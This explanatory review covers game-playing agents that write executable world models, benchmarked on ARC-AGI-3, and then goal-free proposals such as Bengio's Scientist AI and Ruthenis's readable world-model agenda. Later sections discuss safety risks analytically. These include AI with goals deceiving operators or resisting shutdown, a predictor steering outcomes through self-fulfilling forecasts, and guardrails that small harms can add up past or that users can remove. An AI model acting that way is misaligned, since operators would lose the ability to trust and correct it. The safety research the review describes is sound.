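Changing one digit in this function changes the plan for every pile from 3 to 11 stones. A stored policy would have needed nine corrections, one for each pile. The goal is in a separate reward function, so if taking the last stone now loses the game, only that function has to change.

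Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of them newly invented. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, and the two played 100 games with each side going first. The accuracy column gives the share of new test moves the program predicted correctly.

| Game | Hidden information | Accuracy | Result against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | no | 100% | won all 200 |
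| Tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 5 wins, 195 draws |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | no | 100% | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw |
| Generalized chess | no | 100% | won all 200, 189 by forfeit |
| Backgammon | no | 99.9% | won all 200, all by forfeit |
| Quadranto | yes | 100% | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws |
| Bargaining | yes | 98.3% | average payoff of 8.9 against 4.0 |
| Leduc poker | yes | 99.8% | average gain of 0.76 |
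| Hand of war | yes | 98.1% | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws |
| Gin rummy | yes | 74.6% | won nearly all by forfeit |

A player forfeits by making an illegal move or failing to move. The backgammon and chess results mostly show that Gemini couldn't follow the rules without a program, and they are weak evidence of the quality of the planning. Connect four is better evidence, since only three of the 200 games ended in a forfeit.

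The clearest case of wrong code was gin rummy, where Gemini used all 500 requests without writing a correct program. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring was the cause. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that searched with the true rules. It won games against Gemini because Gemini forfeited first.

In games with hidden information, a player has to plan without knowing the opponent's cards. Gemini also writes a function that takes what a player has seen and produces a complete history that would explain it. If a deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, the function might give the opponent the queen. The search averages over many such guesses. Together, the guesses are a rough version of a belief state, but the tests check only that each guess is possible, not that likely hands come up more often than unlikely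 ones.

In Hand of war, about 6% of the guesses failed on new games, and 50 of the agent's 118 losses were forfeits. In a harder version of the experiment, the training records never revealed the hidden cards, even after a game ended. The share of correct guesses on new games then fell to 67% in bargaining and 10% in gin rummy.

A program can also pass nearly all its tests and still play badly. The backgammon agent lost 185 of 200 games to the opponent with the true rules, even though its code had predicted 99.9% of test moves correctly. The cause isn't clear. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that accuracy on random games doesn't show that a program is good enough to play with. Suppose a rule applies to one random move in 1,000. Five recorded games of 40 moves each have only an 18% chance of including it, but a strong opponent may use it in every game.

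### Puzzles with no stated rules

In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with first-time human players. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to model each game, tested it against past moves and simplified it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

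Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which of these steps matter. All the agents could run code, but they were told to maintain different things. One kept only a written description of the game. The others also kept a program, with or without instructions to simplify it and test it by replaying the recorded moves.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and tested program |
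|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program didn't reliably raise the score, and it lowered the score with GPT-5.5. The agent with a tested program scored highest every time, but it also had templates and tools that the others lacked. With GPT-5.5 at the higher effort, it scored 2.3 points more than the agent with a written description, but used 222 million tokens, weighted by price, compared with 68 million. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed every level at maximum effort with either method, scoring 96.0 with a description and 98.8 with a tested program. It was released after the games were public, so its training data may have included them.

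Testing doesn't prevent every mistake. In one game, the agent with the tested program scored 5, while the one with the description scored 91. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision. *Tycho* (Lehmann, 2026) treats the choice of when to build, repair, use or bypass a program as part of the problem, which seems right given how much the program can add to the cost.

The strongest systems of 2026 appear to keep explicit models of the games they play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%. But nobody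 has compared Astra with a version that keeps no such notes, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on them. Marcus (2026), a longtime advocate of symbolic world-models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but noted that no one knows how robust the ability is.

### Short notes in place of a long history

ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system compresses long conversations. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with only its notes, for $26,098, and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved, for $17,332. Although the notes were shorter, relying on them cost more overall, probably because the model had to redo work it hadn't written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports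 a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training can improve an agent's written account of the world. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) divides a language agent into a belief model and a policy, and trains them together. After each observation, the belief model rewrites a short list of claims about the world, each labeled with how certain it is. The policy then sees the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the full history. A person can read the list and, in principle, correct a claim before the agent's next action.

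However, unlike the belief update in control theory, the belief model also receives the goal, so its list may leave out facts needed for a later goal. *PABU* (2026) similarly uses the agent's progress on the task to keep only the information the agent needs for its next steps.

Written beliefs can also be wrong without any record showing the error. *LAMB* (2026) describes agents that drop or misjudge an observation and then get stuck repeating useless actions. In its example, an agent looking for a laptop has ruled out the dresser and keeps considering the bed, the drawer and the shelf. *LAMB* instead stores several hypotheses as lists of numbers, which makes uncertainty easier to preserve but the beliefs harder for a person to read.

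A short belief saves money only if the task is long enough. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to the history, and the alternative is a 300-token belief that the agent rewrites at every step. Over 50 steps, an agent with the full history reads 637,500 tokens. With the belief, the belief model and the policy each read 800 tokens per step, or 80,000 in total. At the prices in Rodionov's study, text that a model has already processed costs a tenth as much as new input, and text that it writes costs six times as much as new input. The full history then costs the same as 86,250 tokens of new input, and the belief the same as 170,000. Under these assumptions, the belief becomes cheaper only after 117 steps.

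The right length for the belief also varies by task. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searched for short programs that update an agent's memory without making the agent less competent, and found that some tasks need much more memory than others. A designer who doesn't know which tasks an agent will face could store the full history and let the agent look up old observations when its notes aren't enough.

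## Proposals for AI with a world-model and no goals

When a language agent writes its own notes, its current goal can affect what it leaves out. Two proposals would avoid this by building a world-model with no goal. The model would answer questions, and people or separate software would make the decisions. The proposals are mainly meant to improve safety, because a system without a goal has no reason to deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

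### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing it, bases its work on the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. If a theory T takes L bits to write down, its weight is proportional to

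P(data | T) · 2⁻ᴸ

A theory that is ten bits longer than another must therefore make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions using these weights. If two theories have equal weight and only one implies that a new drug is deadly, the machine reports a 50% chance that it is. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on either theory and give a confident answer.

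The world model would learn from real data and could then generate artificial examples to train the inference machine, much as Go programs learn from games against themselves. Bengio's group expects this to take less real data than training a single network, because a description of how the world works is usually shorter than a procedure for answering questions about it. They acknowledged that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on small, specialized problems.

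Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a more detailed version with four parts:

- *Contextualization* turns every source into statements that are true or false. Measurements and proofs count as facts, but most other text becomes a record that someone said something.
- The *Predictor* estimates Q(y | x), the probability of statement y given statement x.
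- The *Explainer* suggests unobserved statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor judges how likely they are, and the system can average over several sets of them.
- The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that decides what to ask and which answers to release.

For example, suppose a door is equally likely to be locked or open, and a cleaner leaves a note saying it is locked. If the cleaner writes this note 90% of the time when the door is locked and 20% of the time when it is open, the probability that it is locked rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. If the cleaner also writes it to keep people off wet floors, and so leaves it 60% of the time when the door is open, the probability is only 60%. A network trained to imitate text learns what cleaners write, but the Predictor must also estimate whether the door is locked, because the Explainer has to include whether any claim someone makes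 is true.

Most of the system's knowledge is in the Predictor's weights, so this version mainly separates knowledge from decisions. Anyone can read out a belief by asking about it. A corrected fact can go into x, but the Predictor still has to infer what follows from it. Any goal belongs in the Scaffold.

The Scaffold also contains a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, by at least a set limit. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.3% with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a limit of 1 would block the answer. But small increases can add up. Fifty answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.09 could together multiply the odds of harm by 90,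 so the system also needs a limit on the total increase.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Training moves the Predictor towards the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. Training must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happened after people used its answers. For example, a company would break this rule if it kept whichever version its customers liked best.

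The rule matters most when a forecast can make itself true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the system publishes a forecast between 25% and 75% for the chance of moving up, that becomes the actual chance, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

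Their condition of *consequence-invariance* requires the Predictor to treat two futures alike unless the past or its starting assumptions distinguish them. In this example, up and down are mirror images, so a forecast of 75% when the number is at 5 requires a forecast of 25% when it is at −5. The condition rules out steering to 10, which would require a forecast of 75% at both numbers, but it doesn't rule out steering to 0. When several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect, so someone still has to supply a preference.

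Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group together Predictors with similar training error and prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but it is hard to show that R and C are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. Sampling random networks wouldn't help estimate R either, because almost none of them would predict well enough to belong to the accurate groups.

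Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to show why R might be tiny. To cause widespread harm, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery could misjudge all 10,000 turns for that reason. If 1% of equally accurate Predictors did this, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors follow common patterns.

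LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported no trained system. They specified what contextualization must achieve but gave no finished algorithm for it.

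### A world-model that people could read

Thane Ruthenis wants a world-model that people can read like a program. In *Research Agenda*, posted in September 2025, he proposes a process that would compress a large and varied body of data into a structured description of the world. The world-model would have no planner or policy, but people could search it for knowledge, such as how to enhance human intelligence or make other AI systems safe.

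Ruthenis expects compression to create structure because the shortest description states each shared fact only once. Suppose a record of 500 oaks uses 100 bits per tree, and 80 of those bits are the same for every oak. Describing each tree separately takes 50,000 bits. Storing the shared bits once takes 80 + 500 × 20 = 10,080 bits and lets someone correct a fact about all oaks in one place.

To keep the result readable, the process would measure length in a language that people understand, such as Python. It could invent new concepts, but each definition would add to the length. A neural network would be a long definition because every number in it counts toward the length. Ruthenis therefore expects a chain of short definitions, each simple to someone who knows the earlier ones. He compares reading the result to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

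One reader objected that some Python programs are hard to understand even when they are short. Ruthenis expects some trouble with very short, obscure code, but he replied that his hope rests partly on the universe itself being understandable. Another reader cited Shane Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people can find and understand the part they need. But people wrote Wikipedia for other people to read, and a compression process does not optimize for readability.

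He divides the work into three problems:

- *Learning abstractions:* finding the higher-level concept that a set of details has in common, such as a cell from its molecules. He considers the theory well developed.
- *Recognizing them again:* spotting a known concept in new data, as when the same text box on a news site describes different events each day. He had no formal account of this yet.
- *Assembling the data:* dividing raw data into comparable examples. He had only preliminary ideas.

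The first two problems depend on each other, since learning a concept requires many examples of it, and recognizing those examples requires knowing the concept. The third problem is the least developed part of the plan, but the rest depends on it because it is meant to break this circle. Ruthenis estimated that the whole project would take three to five years, and the agenda includes no working program.

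A researcher in program induction, which studies how to infer programs from examples, thought the plan would require a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that a different approach can make a hard problem easier, as cars let people travel at 120 km/h without breeding faster horses. The researcher pointed out that program induction already uses neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and asked what was new. Ruthenis said he would answer privately, so this objection remains largely unanswered in public.

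### Would capable systems separate their world-models anyway?

In an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argued that capable AI systems will develop a separate world-model even if nobody designs one. Suppose a system plays chess and argues with people. If the tasks are unrelated, it can use a separate model for each. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, the opponent's moves reveal something about their thinking, and the argument may distract them from the board. The system then needs to combine what it knows from both tasks. A planner might need any of this knowledge, so it also helps to keep all of it in a consistent format.

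One reader thought it would be hard for a system to do science unless its world-models were fairly modular and separate from the rest of the system. It would have to consider conflicting hypotheses, update their probabilities, invent new ones, plan cautiously while uncertain, and design inexpensive experiments to choose between them. Ruthenis agreed, though he would describe the models as competing versions of parts of a single model. Interchangeable parts also save storage, just as a record of the maze's boundaries takes far less space than a policy for every possible maze.

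The contrary argument is that mixing a world-model with goals is more efficient, so training will mix them unless designers keep them separate. Goals can affect the categories a system uses. A delivery robot might sort floors only into "clear" and "blocked", which won't help it find the wet ones if its owner later wants it to mop them. Goals can also affect planning. When training adjusts the whole system to earn more reward, the planner learns to start with the options that usually earn reward. Millidge's argument that complete separation is inefficient supports the same view.

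Ruthenis's own account of concepts gives some support to this objection. He notes that people can be grouped by country or by profession, and that no one can recover the concept of a mathematician from national averages. A reader pointed out that training affects which groupings a system learns. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of abstraction it had a use for, but he expected useful targets such as moral philosophy to be more clearly defined than "human values".

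The evidence from trained systems is mixed. Ruthenis acknowledges that a language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, although a model with a unified world-model should. He suspects that current systems aren't capable enough to need a unified world-model, or that they have one and researchers haven't recognized it. The taxi network trained on random routes did develop a map and a separate goal compass, but MuZero's model is most accurate for the moves its own policy prefers.

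The scientific argument is a good reason to expect capable systems to keep their hypotheses interchangeable, but keeping them interchangeable doesn't require categories that are neutral between goals. A pharmacologist can compare ten theories of a drug that all describe it by its effects on patients. Each theory is easy to replace, but all ten might omit a property that matters only to someone who wants to use the drug as a dye.

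### Choosing what to model

A goal also helps an agent decide what to find out. For the delivery robot, checking the lamp was worthwhile only when the result could change its route. A model with no goal has no such rule for when to stop gathering information.

One reader of *Research Agenda* objected that a good world-model needs an agent that wants something, since wanting makes some information more valuable than the rest. The reader's example was wrinkled shirts, which someone could study forever, looking for theorems in the patterns or testing whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Ruthenis replied that designers can choose data about the subject they want to understand. He also said that a model needn't work out every idea in advance. Someone who knows about triangles and light bulbs can imagine a triangular light bulb when needed, and a human operator could choose which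 concepts to combine.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for tools such as databases and simulations. They say the part of the system that learns which tools to use should judge each choice only by whether it improves the Predictor's accuracy. They also require training to give meaningful weight to questions about harm, so the designers' values affect what the Predictor is trained on.

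These replies show that a system can have priorities about what to compute without having preferences about what happens in the world. But something has to set those priorities, and people may do so poorly or slowly. Bengio and colleagues say the safety argument would no longer apply if the Predictor instead learned from the results of its own interactions.

### Adding a planner

Turning an accurate model into an agent takes very little code:

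1. Ask the model how likely the goal is after each available action.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the new observation to the context and repeat.

With ten possible actions, this takes ten questions per step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could do something similar, intentionally or not, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. It recommends a guardrail, along with laws and international treaties, but someone with a copy of the model could remove the guardrail.

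In his earlier post, Ruthenis himself had proposed extracting the world-model from a trained AI, discarding the rest, and adding a planner, either by training a new policy on the model or by writing a search procedure by hand. His later agenda leaves out the agent, but a reader worried that others would combine such a model with reinforcement learning, as they had with language models. Ruthenis agreed that the most powerful algorithms shouldn't be public and proposed sharing them only with people who understood the risk. The reader noted that AI companies had probably made similar plans when they started.

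A model of the world may also contain agents, since predicting people means predicting their plans. One reader feared that a simulated agent might realize it was in a simulation and try to influence whoever used the results. Ruthenis suggested training on physics or biology without data about agents. He also thought a good model would predict the result of a process without simulating every step, just as one can calculate sin(x) without summing an infinite series. The reader answered that agents affect nearly all recorded data, partly by choosing what to observe.

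A guardrail's world model has to include people, because the guardrail must predict how they will react. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio hasn't explicitly said what his world model covers, and that it may include human society and minds. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model can describe a malicious agent without being one, and that accounting for such an agent should raise the estimated risk of harm. They concede that the Predictor's weights might still hold knowledge that never appears in its verbal explanations.

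### Specifying what matters

Even a perfect world-model doesn't specify which outcomes to seek or avoid. A reader of *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* objected that two agents with the same concepts can behave very differently if they have different purposes. Ruthenis agreed that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want paperclips, but claimed that engineers who could read the model could find the concept they wanted and build an agent to pursue it.

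Another reader was optimistic about finding ordinary objects such as chairs in a model, but doubted that any known method could identify human values, because many different values fit the same behaviour. Replying to a similar concern, Ruthenis argued that capable systems have to learn other complicated concepts, including human psychology. He didn't necessarily expect to find "human values" ready-made, but thought the concepts of following a person's intended meaning or accepting correction might be easier to locate. Even with a readable model, people would still have to choose between these targets.

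A Scientist AI's guardrail needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to the designers and say that one able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They expect an imperfect definition to be enough because the Predictor isn't rewarded for avoiding harm and can consider several interpretations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "serious injury" should include psychological injury, and an action has a 50% chance of causing psychological injury. The guardrail can then count this as at least a 10% chance of harm and block the action. This protects against some ambiguities, but not against harms that no plausible reading of the definition covers.

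### The price of leaving out goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI can retain a language model's ability to predict text with the same architecture, data and computing, but they haven't tested this. LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but this claim leaves out the computing each answer takes.

The Explainer could add a lot of computation. If it suggests 20 sets of five statements, the Predictor has to judge 100 statements and then judge the answer once for each set, for a total of 120 evaluations. An equally thorough guardrail would need another 240 to compare releasing the answer with withholding it. A direct answer takes one evaluation. These numbers are illustrative, and the system could answer easy questions directly. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it monitors,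 so running it could take a lot of computation even without the Explainer. A cautious guardrail will also block some harmless and useful answers.

Ruthenis argues that making a world-model readable lengthens it by only a fixed amount. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another through an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. If the interpreter took 10 million bits and the world-model 10 billion, the interpreter would add 0.1% to the length. But this result doesn't limit how long it takes to find the readable program or to run it.

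Ruthenis was much less optimistic about a related design in which a language model keeps its world-model as text and plans by consulting it. He expected it to need orders of magnitude more computing power than would be available in the near future, and more still if people had to be able to read the text. In 2026, agents playing ARC-AGI-3 wrote and used models of small puzzle games, but a model of biology would be much larger.

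One reader of Ruthenis's agenda guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that readability would set a system back by about four generations of GPT, making a readable model from GPT-10 about as useful as GPT-6. Neither Ruthenis nor Bengio's group has measured the penalty. They would need to train a goal-free model and an ordinary system on the same data with the same amount of computing power, then compare how well and how quickly each answers new questions.
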